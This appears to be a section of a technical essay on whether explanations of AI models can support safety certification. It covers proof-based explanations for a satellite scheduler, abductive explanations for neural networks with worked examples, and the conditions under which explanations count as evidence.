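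For some systems, an explanation can be a statement that a computer proves. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) explains the decisions of a program that schedules photographs for Earth observation satellites. Engineers wrote the program's rules as explicit constraints on storage, timing and contact with ground stations, and a solver searches for the best schedule that obeys them, so the program isn't a learned model.

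When an operator asks why the program rejected a request, Khan's method forces the request into the schedule. If no valid schedule then exists, it removes the constraints one at a time and puts back each one whose removal makes a schedule possible. The remaining constraints form a minimal infeasible subset, meaning that they can't all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. If a valid schedule does exist, the method reports which other requests it would displace and how much value the mission would lose.

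In Khan's test case, three satellites depend on one ground station in Svalbard. Two never come within its range. The third does, but it has only 1.6 GB of free storage and each photograph needs 1.8 GB. Some requests therefore fail for two reasons, and a complete explanation has to include both.

Seven of the ten requests were impossible, and their explanations cited 15 constraints in total. The solver confirmed that each set of constraints made its request impossible and that every constraint in the set was necessary. When Khan relaxed the cited constraints, all seven requests became possible. A post-hoc method that only inspected the finished schedule named an unnecessary cause for two of the seven. It also missed a cause for each of the three requests that had two causes.

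The method guarantees the perfect score, and the comparison treats Khan's own explanations as the correct answers, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The test also covers only one purpose-built case, and the rival method considered only one candidate photograph per request. Computing time is manageable but grows quickly, from about 0.2 seconds per explanation with 25 requests to 11 seconds with 200.

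Even when an explanation is proven correct, the applicant can still choose which one to present. The constraints $x \geq 1$, $x \leq 0$ and $x \leq -1$ contain two minimal infeasible subsets, because the first constraint conflicts with each of the others. Either subset is a correct explanation, and the order in which the method removes constraints determines which one it finds. The proof also applies only to the constraints as written, not to the satellites. If an engineer entered the wrong figure for free storage, the explanation would be valid for the program but wrong about the spacecraft.

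### Sufficient features for a neural network

Logic-based methods extend this kind of proof to learned models. An abductive explanation of a prediction at $x$ is a set $S$ of features that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other features take:

$$\text{for every allowed } x', \quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x).$$

The set must also be minimal, which means that it loses the guarantee if any feature drops out.

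Suppose the taxi warning sounds whenever the score $3x_1 - x_2$ is above 0, where speed $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 3 and distance $x_2$ ranges from 0 to 4. For the aircraft with speed 2 and distance 1, there are three cases to check.

| Held fixed | Lowest possible score | Guarantees a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 − 4 = −4 | No |
| Distance | 0 − 1 = −1 | No |
| Speed | 6 − 4 = 2 | Yes |

The abductive explanation is therefore speed alone. SHAP also attributed the warning entirely to speed, but only because this aircraft's distance was average. The abductive explanation proves that, at this speed, the warning would occur at any allowed distance.

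The same definition reveals the dormant sensor from the separation theorem. If the model is $3x_1 - x_2 - 10v$ and $v$ can range from 0 to 1, fixing the speed no longer guarantees a warning, because the score can fall to −8. The explanation has to include both speed and $v$, although $v$ was 0 in every test and its SHAP value was 0. The definition also reveals the sensor in the version of the model whose slope is zero at every certification input, where the gradient did not.

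Checking a network is much harder than checking a formula. A set of features is sufficient exactly when no adversarial example changes only the other features, so checking sufficiency means proving that none exists. Such verification problems are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the search for a sufficient set by working on a simplified version of the network and adding detail as needed. A set that is sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original, though it may be larger than necessary.

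*FAME* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. It computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for whole sets of inputs and measures how far its explanations might be from minimal ones. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where exact methods become intractable. The runway network's input has 49 times as many pixels as each of those photographs.

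For images, these methods usually prove the guarantee only for small changes to the free pixels, and this restriction can hide what a certifier is looking for. For example, if each input to the taxi warning may change by at most 0.1, the warning sounds under every allowed change, so the explanation is the empty set and omits the dormant sensor.

A true explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the sign detector fires if an image contains either the sign or the painted line. For an image with both, the sign and the line are each a correct minimal explanation. An applicant could report only the sign, with a proof, although the detector would also fire for a line with no sign. To rule that out, the certifier would need to test images that show only the line.

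Even so, a proof, unlike a heat map, gives the certifier a guarantee she can check on the submitted weights without trusting the applicant. Manipulating the model's gradients doesn't help the applicant, because the proof concerns the outputs. Hatherley and colleagues quote Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, which would make the model unnecessary. An abductive explanation avoids this problem because it makes a much smaller claim, which can be entirely true.

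### Three uses and their conditions

The least demanding use of an explanation is to suggest possible faults to test. Any explanation can serve this purpose, even an unfaithful one, as long as someone tests each suspected fault on the model itself. But a heat map that highlights nothing suspicious isn't evidence of safety, so the auditor also needs tests that don't depend on the map. The stress tests that Vinuesa and colleagues propose fit this use well.

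An explanation can also support an argument that rests mainly on other evidence, such as a measured miss rate or tests with edited images. The explanation should do clearly better than its random controls, and the certifier should know how often it reveals the relevant fault. For the runway network, she could have someone train copies on images whose visual style indicates where the corners are, then measure how much those copies rely on content. If they also scored about 80%, the original's 82% would add nothing to the argument. The applicant should fix the method before anyone sees the results, and the main argument should still hold if the explanation turns out to be wrong. For a runtime monitor, a measured miss rate on realistic failures is enough, whatever the monitor's components mean.

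An explanation can support a safety claim on its own only if it is a proven statement about the exact model in service. The proof must cover every input that could occur, including those absent from the certification data, and the statement must imply the safety claim, not just make it more likely. Separate evidence must show that the inputs and constraints describe the real world correctly. Khan's certificates can meet these conditions for the narrow claim that a request is impossible under the written rules. LIME, SHAP and heat maps can't meet them without further proof about the model.

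Small models with a few well-understood inputs might also qualify. A certifier could prove that the taxi warning with the extra sensor sounds at every speed above 4/3 while the sensor reads 0, and could accept that as a safety property. The corresponding proof for the sign detector would have to cover every image a camera might take of a No Entry sign, and nobody knows how to define that set precisely enough for a verifier.
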